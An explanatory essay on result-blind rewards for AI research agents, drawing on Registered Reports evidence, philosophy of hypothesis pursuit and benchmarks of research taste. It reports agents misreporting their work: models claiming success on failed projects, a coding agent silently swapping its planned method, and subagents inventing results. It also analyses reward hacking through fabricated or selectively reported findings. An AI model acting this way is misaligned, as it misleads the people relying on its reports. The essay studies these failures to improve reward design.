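# Result-blind rewards for AI research agents and the problem of learning which hypotheses are worth testing

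## Rewards that ignore results, and what they protect

A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and reports the results. It usually consists of a large language model, which has learnt to write prose and code from a great deal of text, and tools for searching the literature, running programs and saving files. Developers can improve the agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts.

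Unlike a result-based reward, a result-blind reward depends only on the question, the plan and the conduct of the study, not on what the experiment found. An agent therefore gains no reward by inventing or exaggerating a finding. But results are also evidence about which hypotheses were worth testing, and an agent whose reward never reflects them might not develop scientific taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments that prove worth the effort.

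Human scientists have long worked under result-based rewards, because journals prefer positive findings and careers depend on publishing in them. Some journals and funders have tried to change this, and most of the evidence on what a result-blind reward protects comes from their experience.

### How an agent earns a reward it does not deserve

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, and it requires no intent to deceive. Suppose a scoring rule gives one point for a report that confirms the hypothesis and none for a null result (one that does not support the hypothesis). If one in five of the agent's hypotheses would pass an honest test, honest reports earn an average of 0.2 points per study, while reports that always claim success earn a full point as long as nobody checks. Real and embellished successes score the same, so if the model occasionally embellishes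 by accident, training rewards those attempts and the model embellishes more often.

The crudest version is invented data, where the report contains numbers no experiment produced. In principle it is also the easiest to catch, because a log of what the agent ran won't contain a matching experiment.

Selective reporting is harder to catch, since every number in the report can be genuine. The agent runs many variants of an analysis and presents the one that worked. At the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, a single test of a non-existent effect comes out positive one time in twenty. The chance that at least one of twenty independent tests does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, explains why cheap experiments make this worse. She writes about people who run behavioural experiments on language models, but the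 reasoning also applies to agents that do their experiments on a computer. Recruiting human participants takes enough time and money to limit how many variants anyone tries. Another run with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, and the choices of model, prompt, settings and exclusion rules can be combined into thousands of defensible versions of one study. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have used accurate numbers to report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring.

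An agent overclaims when its data are real but its conclusion goes beyond them. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, documented this while trying to take machine-learning ideas from a first sketch to a finished paper with little human help. They split the work into six stages, from generating ideas to outlining the paper, and ran each stage as a separate agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did the programming, the experiments and the writing. Three of the four projects failed, but the models kept reporting success. One announced a validated hypothesis and a system that matched the baseline, the existing method used for comparison. The faults that Trehan and Chopra list against such claims include an error of zero that reflected only a dummy signal, and a baseline that reached less than a tenth of its reported score. The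 coding agent also changed experiments when they became difficult. It mistook a slow training run for a fault and swapped the planned method for a simpler one, so even an accurate account of the outcome would have described a different study.

Four attempts with models from 2025 show that overclaiming occurs, but they are far too few to estimate how often. Trehan and Chopra prompted existing models and did not train them for this work, so the models already had the habit and did not learn it from a reward for positive findings in the pipeline. A result-blind reward would stop reinforcing the habit. But because the reward stays the same whatever the report claims, it would not penalise overclaiming unless the check on the conduct of the study also covers the accuracy of the report.

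### Preregistration and the Registered Report

Reviewers who see the results can add to the pressure unintentionally. The one project that Trehan and Chopra completed found that a method for detecting jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training, did not work well. A conference for papers with AI first authors accepted the paper. The human reviewer called the work technically sound but listed as a weakness that its contribution was primarily a negative result, and thought it would have mattered more if it had included an alternative method.

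Preregistration, the older of two remedies, has researchers record their hypothesis and analysis plan before anyone sees the data. This guards against p-hacking, which is trying analyses until one gives a significant result, and against HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), which is presenting a pattern found in the data as if it had been predicted. But the reward can still depend on the result, because a journal can reject a preregistered study for finding nothing.

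A Registered Report is a journal article that the editors accept for its question and plan, before the results exist. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists. At Stage 1, the authors submit an introduction and a detailed plan, and reviewers ask whether the study can answer a coherent question of sufficient scientific interest. If it can, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, which guarantees publication regardless of the outcome, as long as the authors follow the agreed methods and discuss the findings appropriately. The authors then collect their data and submit the finished paper at Stage 2. They may add exploratory analyses, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and the editor has to approve them.

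A result-blind reward for a research agent works the same way. The agent submits a question and a plan. An advance judge, the person or model that scores a proposed study before its results exist, sets the size of the reward. The agent receives that reward if it then carries out the plan properly.

The analogy is loose because publication is only part of what a scientist gains from a study. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) matched 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary articles each, and found that articles with more positive findings drew more citations in both groups. A scientist therefore still stands to gain from a positive result, even after the journal has promised to print a null one. A training reward could ignore results completely, so the evidence from scientists is about a weaker intervention than a developer could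 use.

### A flat reward and an importance-scored reward

A result-based reward is a function R(*q*, *d*, *c*, *y*) of the question *q*, the plan *d*, the conduct of the study *c* and its result *y*. A result-blind reward leaves out *y*. It can take two forms, which behave very differently.

The flat version pays the same for every sound study. Let *s*(*d*, *c*) equal 1 when the plan is sound and the agent followed it, and 0 otherwise. Then

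R = *s*(*d*, *c*).

The importance-scored version multiplies this by *v*(*q*), the score that the advance judge gives the question before any data exist:

R = *s*(*d*, *c*) × *v*(*q*).

Registered Reports resemble the importance-scored version, except that a plan is accepted or rejected instead of scored on a scale. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes replication studies that all went through this format at the journal *eLife*. It gives the importance of the question and the quality of the method as the two grounds for acceptance, and argues that this gives researchers an incentive to ask important questions. A journal that accepted any competent plan would resemble the flat version.

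Under the flat version, a careful study of whether renaming a variable changes a program's speed earns as much as a careful study of how a disease spreads, and it takes much less work. The agent therefore has no incentive to choose better questions. Under the importance-scored version, the incentive comes from the advance judge's opinion. The agent can learn what the judge considers important, including the judge's errors, which may include a leaning towards cautious questions. The results of the studies never correct the agent or the judge. The worry that a result-blind reward teaches nothing about choosing problems therefore applies fully to the flat version. How far it applies to the importance-scored version depends on how good the judge is.

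The two versions protect reporting equally. Because *y* is not in the formula, an agent gains nothing by turning a null result into a positive one. This protection does not extend to *c*. An agent that skips the experiment and makes up a plausible null result avoids the work and still collects the whole reward if the judge believes the experiment took place. Result-blind rewards therefore still need either logs that the agent cannot edit or an independent re-run, in which another party repeats the experiment using records and evaluation code that the agent cannot alter. An agent can also earn a result-blind reward with uninformative null results that take little work to produce.

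### What happened to positive results in human science

The best-known comparison comes from psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports published in the field by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. They counted only the first hypothesis in each article, which the results supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

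O'Mahony's larger and more closely matched sample also had fewer supported hypotheses among Registered Reports. In a newer, small study, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found only ten Registered Reports with hypotheses in sport and exercise science and matched them to 59 traditional articles by journal and year. The first hypothesis was supported in 70% of the Registered Reports and 86% of the traditional articles, a gap that could be chance (p = .095). When every hypothesis was counted, the rates were 54% and 79%, a clearly significant difference, though several hypotheses from one article are not independent evidence.

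Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure that a trial chiefly exists to test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication. All of the later ones had been, on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which required investigators to name their primary outcome in advance. These trials are evidence about preregistration rather than result-blind rewards, since nobody promised the investigators a reward for a null result. They are still useful here because an earlier analysis by the institute found that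 97% of trials this size were published, so unpublished null results cannot explain the early successes.

In Kaplan and Irvin's data, 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their headline result afterwards, about half of the trials might have reported success, which is not far from the 57% success rate of the earlier trials.

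Registration alone has a much patchier record. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, coded 2,006 sports-science articles from 2024 and found a difference between preregistered and other studies that was statistically significant but negligible in effect size. Outright failures were nearly twice as common among the preregistered studies, 28% against 15%, so "negligible" may slightly understate the difference. In parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared confirmatory studies on a University of Edinburgh registry with unregistered papers in the same journals over the same years. The registry's administrators review each plan closely and ask for revisions to almost every one. Wiseman and Watt also summarise a study of psychology articles preregistered only on an ordinary registry, where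 nobody reviews the plan, which found no significant difference. An older paper on parapsychology, *Registered reports*, covers a journal that ran a prototype of that format from 1976 to 1992.

| Source | Field | Commitment made in advance | Positive, with commitment | Positive, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Psychology | Registered Report | 44% | 96% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Sport science | Registered Report | 54% | 79% |
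| *Registered reports* | Parapsychology | Early form of Registered Report | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Kaplan and Irvin | Large heart trials | Compulsory registration | 8% | 57% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Parapsychology | Registry that reviews plans | 16% | 46.6% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Sport science | Preregistration of any kind | 45% | 56% |
| Earlier study, in Wiseman and Watt | Psychology | Ordinary registry | about 68% | about 68% |

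The rows count hypotheses in different ways, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the large gaps occur where somebody reviewed the plan or compelled the registration, and the small ones where authors mostly policed themselves. Wiseman and Watt suggest that scrutiny makes the difference, and the evidence on compliance is consistent with this. Bennett and colleagues found that, of the 134 preregistered sports-science papers that stated a hypothesis, 93 (69%) had a registration that contained either no hypothesis or a different one. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* describes an analysis in which papers' reported criteria matched, on average, 60% of what the authors had registered. The researcher behind it attributed this to busy people and small deviations, and did not suggest fraud.

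Agents may be easier to hold to a plan than people are, because a program can compare the plan with the log of what ran. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) takes a first step in that direction with ReplicatorBench, which gives agents published claims from the social and behavioural sciences, only some of which replicate. Each agent must preregister a plan for the replication and then carry it out, and its score depends partly on whether it keeps to the plan. The paper uses this score to evaluate agents and not as a training reward, but the benchmark shows that one can try to score *s*(*d*, *c*).

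### Less distortion, or weaker hypotheses?

A lower share of positive results could have two causes. Advance commitment may remove false positives and bring hidden null results into print. Or the people who commit in advance may test hypotheses that are less likely to be true, such as doubtful published claims they want to check. *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect* makes the general point that sets of studies can differ in how often the effects they test are real, and that this alone changes how far one can trust their published results.

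A little arithmetic separates the two readings part of the way. Let *p* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, *w* the statistical power (the chance that a study detects an effect that exists) and α the false-positive rate. If researchers report everything honestly, the expected share of positive results is

P = *p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × α.

If *w* is 80%, a common target, and α is 5%, the 44% in psychology's Registered Reports corresponds to a *p* of 52%, so about half of the hypotheses were true. No value of *p* yields the 96% in ordinary articles, because honest reporting would give only 80% even if every hypothesis were true. Bennett and colleagues use the same reasoning to call the high success rates in earlier sports science implausible. On these assumptions, distortion accounts for at least 16 points of the 52-point gap between the two kinds of article, and for more if ordinary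 studies have less than 80% power, as many in psychology probably do.

How much of the gap weaker hypotheses in the Registered Reports explain depends on *p* in the ordinary articles, which Scheel and colleagues' comparison does not measure. If 60% of the ordinary articles' hypotheses were true, honest reporting would have given 50% positive results, and weaker hypotheses would explain only 6 points of the gap. If 80% were true, honest reporting would have given 65%, and weaker hypotheses would explain 21 points.

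Replication gives a rough idea of which explanation is closer to the truth. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers new tests of 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, with samples large enough to almost always detect a real effect of the original size. The original pattern reappeared with statistical significance for 151 of them (55.1%). If psychology's 96% shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to about 53%, only 9 points above the rate for Registered Reports. This estimate is rough because the claims come from many fields besides psychology, and a replication can fail even when the original claim is true. But it suggests that distortion explains most of the gap.

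Parapsychology is a useful case because, if psychic abilities do not exist, *p* is zero in every group of studies, and no group can have weaker hypotheses than another. Honest, competent studies should then come out positive about 5% of the time, whether or not anyone registers them. In the two comparisons, the positive rate was 28.4% and 46.6% for the unregistered papers, and 8.4% and 16% for the committed ones. On that assumption, the quality of the hypotheses explains none of the difference. Wiseman and Watt, who say only that the effects are possibly non-existent, warn that the groups may still differ in statistical power, methodological quality or the opportunity for fraud. The registered studies probably had problems of their own, since 16% is well above 5%. Also, only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies on the registry had posted any results.

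The heart trials are harder to interpret. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some versions of the weaker-hypotheses explanation. Trials compared treatments with placebos about as often after 2000 as before (64% and 60%), and all of the treatments had already passed the early testing that US drug approval requires. They cannot rule out that better routine care left new treatments less to improve, which would have weakened the later hypotheses without anyone choosing weaker ones. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because registration began for every trial at the same time as these changes, Kaplan and Irvin decline to call it the cause. Their results for deaths from any cause slightly support the distortion explanation, because investigators cannot easily redefine death after the fact and this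 outcome changed least. By their count, 5 early trials and 1 later trial reduced total mortality, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.29), and so few early trials had succeeded on this outcome that the number had little room to fall.

This evidence doesn't show whether advance acceptance leads people to ask duller questions. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) examined this more directly by asking 353 researchers to review and compare papers in psychology and neuroscience, 29 of them Registered Reports and 57 ordinary articles on similar topics. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* recounts that the reviewers scored 19 criteria, eight of them before they learnt the study's results. Registered Reports scored much higher on the rigour of method and analysis and on overall quality, but ratings of novelty and creativity did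 not differ. With only 29 Registered Reports, these estimates are uncertain, and the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* gives a range for novelty from a modest advantage for Registered Reports to a slight disadvantage. One of the study's lead authors stresses there that papers were not randomly assigned to the format.

Novelty ratings do not measure *p* either, because a new idea can be unlikely to work or nearly certain to. A researcher who tests an unlikely idea because a null result no longer prevents publication will lower the share of positive results without distorting anything.

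A developer could use research agents to run the experiment missing from the human data. Copies of one agent would test the same list of hypotheses, and only the reward would differ, result-based for some copies and result-blind for the others. Because both groups test the same hypotheses, *p* is equal, and any difference in the share of positive claims measures distortion. Other copies could choose their own hypotheses under each reward, which would show whether the reward also changes what they decide to test.

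## What makes a hypothesis worth testing

An importance-scored reward needs a judge who can tell good hypotheses from bad ones before they are tested, and a hypothesis can be good in at least four ways. It may be likely to be true, or it may be important if true. Testing it may be informative whatever the result, because nobody can confidently predict it. Or the test may require few resources. These qualities often conflict. A claim that every expert already believes is probably true, so testing it will probably teach them nothing. A new treatment for a common cancer would matter a great deal if it worked, but most new treatments don't work.

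### Pursuing an idea without believing it

Philosophers of science separate the decision to pursue an idea, by testing or developing it, from the decision to accept it as true. Charles Sanders Peirce (1901), in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, gave an economic reason why the first decision matters. Disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, and the number of untested hypotheses may be enormous. Researchers will therefore rarely reach the truth unless they are fairly good at guessing which hypotheses to try early. Peirce relied on this talent only for choosing what to test, so a researcher with poor instincts can still test a hypothesis properly.

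In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce advised that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, researchers should test the quick one first, even if it looks much less likely. Suppose a researcher has two rival explanations and will stop as soon as one passes its test. The quick test takes 3 days and has a 10% chance of success, while the slow one takes 30 days and has a 60% chance. Starting with the quick test takes 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 days on average, and starting with the slow one takes 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 31.2 days. In general, running the tests in descending order of probability of success divided by duration minimizes the average time in this situation.

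Peirce thought estimates of likelihood were mostly subjective and deserved little weight except in extreme cases. He could take this view because choosing a hypothesis to test, he wrote, "commits us to nothing" and only adds it to a list of those awaiting trial.

Peirce's *Economy of Research* extends the reasoning to how far a study should go. As knowledge of a subject becomes more precise, each further improvement is worth less and takes more resources. A researcher should therefore start with the study that yields the most for the resources spent, and continue until further work on it yields no more than starting another would. Peirce also valued knowledge for making other knowledge easier to acquire. Both points matter for a judge who scores questions in advance, since the tenth confirmation of a result is worth less than the first, and a dull measurement can be valuable if many later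 studies need it.

The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed a different rule in 1977 for research traditions, which are families of theories with shared assumptions and methods. According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), the rule is that it is rational to pursue a tradition whose ability to solve problems is improving faster than any rival's. A scientist can therefore work on a young approach that is improving quickly and still accept an older one that has solved more problems so far. Von Eckardt criticises the rule, focusing particularly on whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. The rule has a more basic limitation for a research agent, because a new hypothesis has no track record from which to calculate a rate of progress.

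More recent work has largely returned to Peirce's approach of weighing the benefits of pursuing a hypothesis against the resources needed to test it. Nyrup (2014), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, argues that if a hypothesis would explain a great deal, that is chiefly a reason to pursue it, not to believe it. The case for pursuit grows with the value of learning whether the hypothesis is true. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, applies similar standards to experiments, judging them by what we could learn from them, how likely they are to succeed and how feasible they are. He adds that experiments worth pursuing typically address several questions at once, so a judge who scores one hypothesis at a time may undervalue them.

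Importance also depends on whose goals count. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer hold in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that it is rational for someone to pursue something only relative to a set of goals. A finding that is very valuable to a hospital may have no value to a physicist. Any importance score *v*(*q*) therefore depends on a choice of goals, even if the developer doesn't make that choice deliberately.

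### Three hypotheses, three rankings

A small example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose that a perfect test of any hypothesis costs 1 unit, perhaps a week of a team's work, and that benefits come in the same units. A research agent can choose among three hypotheses:

- Hypothesis A has a probability of 0.98, and people already act on it. Finding it false would save them 10.
- Hypothesis B has a probability of 0.5 and is worth 4 if true.
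- Hypothesis C has a probability of 0.03 and is worth 100 if true.

Because everybody already acts on A, only a negative result would change what they do. The expected benefit of testing A is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so subtracting the cost of 1 leaves a net value of −0.8. Nobody will act on B or C until a test succeeds, so the benefit comes from a positive result. The net value is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 for B and 0.03 × 100 − 1 = 2 for C.

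These values for B and C hold only if acting on an untested hypothesis is risky. If people could try B at no risk, they would do so without a test, and the test would be worth nothing. The loss from acting on a false hypothesis must be at least 4 for B and at least 3.1 for C.

Information gives another way to compare the three. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a perfect test of a hypothesis with probability *p*, the expected information is

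H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is one measure of expected belief shift, or how much a result changes an observer's beliefs on average. A positive result for C would be surprising enough to carry about 5 bits, but it would occur only 3% of the time. The usual negative result carries 0.04 bits, so the average is 0.19 bits.

| Hypothesis | Probability of a positive result | Expected information (bits) | Net value |
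|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.14 | −0.8 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.19 | 2 |

Ranking by hit rate, the share of tests that come out positive, gives A, B, C. Ranking by expected information gives B, C, A. Ranking by net value gives C, B, A, the reverse of the hit-rate order.

An agent that earned a point for every confirmed hypothesis would therefore learn to test claims like A, even if it never fabricated anything. A hundred such studies would produce about 98 confirmations but an expected loss of 80 units, while a hundred studies like C would produce about 3 confirmations and an expected gain of 200. For an agent to learn from results which hypotheses are worth testing, its reward has to reflect how much those results were worth.

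Net value is the right standard in principle, but it needs numbers that are hard to get. C's lead depends on a probability of 3%. At 2% it only ties with B, and at 1% its net value is zero. A judge would have to tell a 3% chance from a 1% chance before the experiment, which is the kind of estimate Peirce distrusted. The figure of 100 for C's importance is no easier to justify.

### Trivial truths, useful nulls and bad luck

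Whether a data set contains an odd or an even number of files is as uncertain as a coin toss until somebody counts them. Counting takes almost no effort and yields a full bit of information, as much as the test of B, and the answer will be true. But nobody would do anything differently after learning it, so the study is worthless. An agent rewarded only for belief shift could earn rewards for any number of such studies, and it could produce them much faster than a person could.

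A null result, by contrast, can be worth more than most positive ones. Suppose a popular line of research will take another 100 units of work and depends on an assumption that its followers consider 90% likely. A perfect test that takes 1 unit of work has a 10% chance of saving all 100, so the expected net saving is 9 units. This case is like A, but with more at stake and more doubt. A reward for positive findings would give no credit for the null result that saves the work.

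A null result justifies abandoning a line of work only if the test would probably have detected the effect. If a hypothesis starts with a 50% probability of being true and the test has a 5% false-positive rate, a null result lowers that probability to 5% when the test has 95% power, but only to 42% when it has 30% power. An agent can therefore report a null result accurately and still be wrong to conclude that the hypothesis has failed.

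A well-chosen test that fails is the hardest case to judge. C was the best choice of the three, but its test will come out negative 97 times out of 100, and anyone who judges the choice by its outcome will then call it a mistake. Even ten tests of hypotheses like C will all fail about 74% of the time. A test can also miss a real effect, and a study with 80% power misses one in five. A single choice should therefore be judged by what the researcher could have known beforehand.

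A long record of outcomes, though, can reveal much more about a researcher's taste than a single result can. If a researcher gave each of 300 independent hypotheses a 3% chance of success and every one failed, the estimates were almost certainly too high, because with accurate estimates all 300 would fail only about once in 10,000 times.

### Choosing problems and designing experiments

Some people who study scientific taste in language models distinguish strategic taste, the ability to choose a problem, from tactical taste, the ability to choose an experiment. They compare the first to picking which mountain to climb and the second to picking the route. Choosing among A, B and C takes strategic taste. A researcher with only tactical taste might find a very efficient way to answer a trivial question, such as how many files a data set contains.

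Tests of taste differ in which part they measure and in who or what decides the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores models by how often they agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Other tests compare a model's judgements with the citations that papers later received. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the tactical part in the most detail. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its benchmark fixes the problem and measures only the other two abilities.

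TasteVal has eight tasks from AI development, including selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also published a sample task that they did not use. Its aim is to select 500 million tokens (fragments of words) of training text from about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model of fixed design predicts unseen text as well as possible.

The benchmark divides the work between two agents to keep taste separate from programming skill. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets their results. A Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs and runs them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data, but its final grade comes from a second set that it never sees.

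Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same Coder and limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. They then calculated a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert including salary. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. Final scores relative to the experts' did not accelerate in the same way and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, so the recent change is mostly in how quickly models reach a good result. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than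 the figure for any one model, because a model's multiplier can vary enormously between tasks.

The models still had weaknesses as experimenters. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A research agent that rarely repeats experiments can mistake noise for a finding, and so overclaim without intending to deceive.

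More time spent thinking may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and stopping conditions before the results came in. This was in effect a form of preregistration, which the model adopted because it was useful for planning. The multiplier for this version was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement.

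Predicting results is directly related to taste, because an experiment whose outcome the agent can foresee yields little information and may not be worth running. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, the best model's error was about halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeated the previous score, and the estimated minimum that random variation would allow.

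TasteVal provides little evidence about originality. None of the 540 submissions from 18 models had a main component that was new to the literature. But neither did any of the human experts' submissions, of which 72% combined published components and 20% followed existing recipes. The tasks may reward skilful adaptation more than invention.

They also have a clear measure of success, which much real research lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts could see the scores when they did the tasks, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

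TasteVal does not measure the choice of problem, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. In the earlier example, it could show how efficiently an agent can test C, but not whether the agent would choose C over A. It can use results to measure taste because every task has a score that its designers fixed in advance. No comparable score exists for the choice of problem.

### Honest agents with poor judgement

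An agent can also report its work honestly and still choose badly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the input data for a tabular model no longer resemble its training data. Kirgis and colleagues call the method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper.

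Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both main runs. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 for its own model use and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the finished papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Subagents (helpers started by the main agent) invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time. Before the study, 7 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick.

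The agents failed because of how they chose and interpreted their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, an inability to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and budget, and a growing neglect of instructions. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and abandoned them too soon. Because they started with their most ambitious ideas, they discarded those first and ended up with the weakest. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5.

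In the paper on detecting changed data, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, got an underpowered null result, and concluded that no such signal could reveal a change. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the project, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest without making the experiments more informative.

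Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. The study's design may have encouraged this, because each agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had failed to answer the question. An honest but weak negative paper was the easiest way to finish.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Another run on the changed-data question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced many of the same failures, though that agent also recorded its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the research questions, so the results concern how agents choose hypotheses and experiments within a problem, not how they choose the problem. They also didn't train the agents with a result-blind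 reward, so the study can't show what the agents would have learned from one.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better on TasteVal. Its multiplier as the Researcher was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.78 that includes the expert level. The two studies use very different measures, so comparing them directly is risky, but the contrast is consistent with the drop in TasteVal scores when the scoring method was hidden. An agent may experiment efficiently when it can use a score to track its progress, but judge poorly when it has to decide for itself what counts as progress.

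A reward based only on whether the reports matched the logs would have given both rejected papers full marks. To score them lower, a result-blind reward would have to depend on whether the experiments could answer the questions. A competent judge could have found much of the evidence for that in the plans, since the artificial data sets and the small number of signals were visible before any result came in.

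## The argument that result-blind rewards cannot teach scientific taste

A judge can find faults in a plan before the study begins, but usually can't tell whether the hypothesis will turn out to be true. The argument that result-blind rewards cannot teach scientific taste starts from this gap, and it has four premises:

1. The reward shapes which hypotheses the agent chooses.
2. A result-blind reward carries no information about results beyond the advance judge's score.
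3. Results contain information that the judge lacks.
4. Scientific taste requires that information.

If all four are true, training can bring the agent up to the judge's level of foresight and no further.

The closest published version of this argument is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025). They use the term "human prejudgement" for rewards that depend on an expert's opinion of an action rather than its consequences, such as an expert's judgement of an experiment suggested by a scientist agent. They argue that such rewards usually limit performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer rewards based on measurements of the world, such as the tensile strength of the materials found by an agent searching for stronger ones. They propose a research programme but do not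 test whether the limit exists.

### Why results have no effect on the training

The second premise follows from the way reinforcement learning works. Suppose the agent proposes question *q* with probability π(*q*) and carries out every plan properly, so that *s* = 1. It then earns *v*(*q*), the judge's score, and its average reward over all the questions it might propose is

J = Σ π(*q*) × *v*(*q*).

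Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises J. In the simplest method, policy gradient, the expected change is proportional to

Σ π(*q*) × *v*(*q*) × ∇ log π(*q*),

where ∇ log π(*q*) is the direction that makes the agent more likely to propose *q*. The only thing in this formula that distinguishes a good question from a bad one is the judge's score. Imagine two worlds in which the judge gives the same scores but opposite hypotheses are true. The expected training would be identical in both.

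Compare a result-based reward that pays *v*(*q*) only when the test succeeds, which happens with probability *p*(*q*). The expected change becomes proportional to

Σ π(*q*) × *p*(*q*) × *v*(*q*) × ∇ log π(*q*).

A question that the judge likes but that never works now has no influence on the agent.

An agent maximizes the result-blind reward by always proposing a question with the judge's highest score. If the judge scores a thousand questions with some random error in each score, the top question probably ranks first partly because the judge overrated it. A heavily trained agent may therefore choose worse questions than their scores suggest.

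The derivation has one small exception. Plans that are too difficult for the agent to complete earn nothing because *s* = 0, so the agent can learn from experience which studies it can carry out, though not which of them will succeed.

### Two kinds of hypothesis with the same score

Suppose an agent that works on language models can propose hypotheses about training data or about model architecture. Both kinds would be equally valuable if true and take equal work to test, and the judge gives both the same score. Accurate tests would confirm 10% of the data hypotheses but only 2% of the architecture hypotheses.

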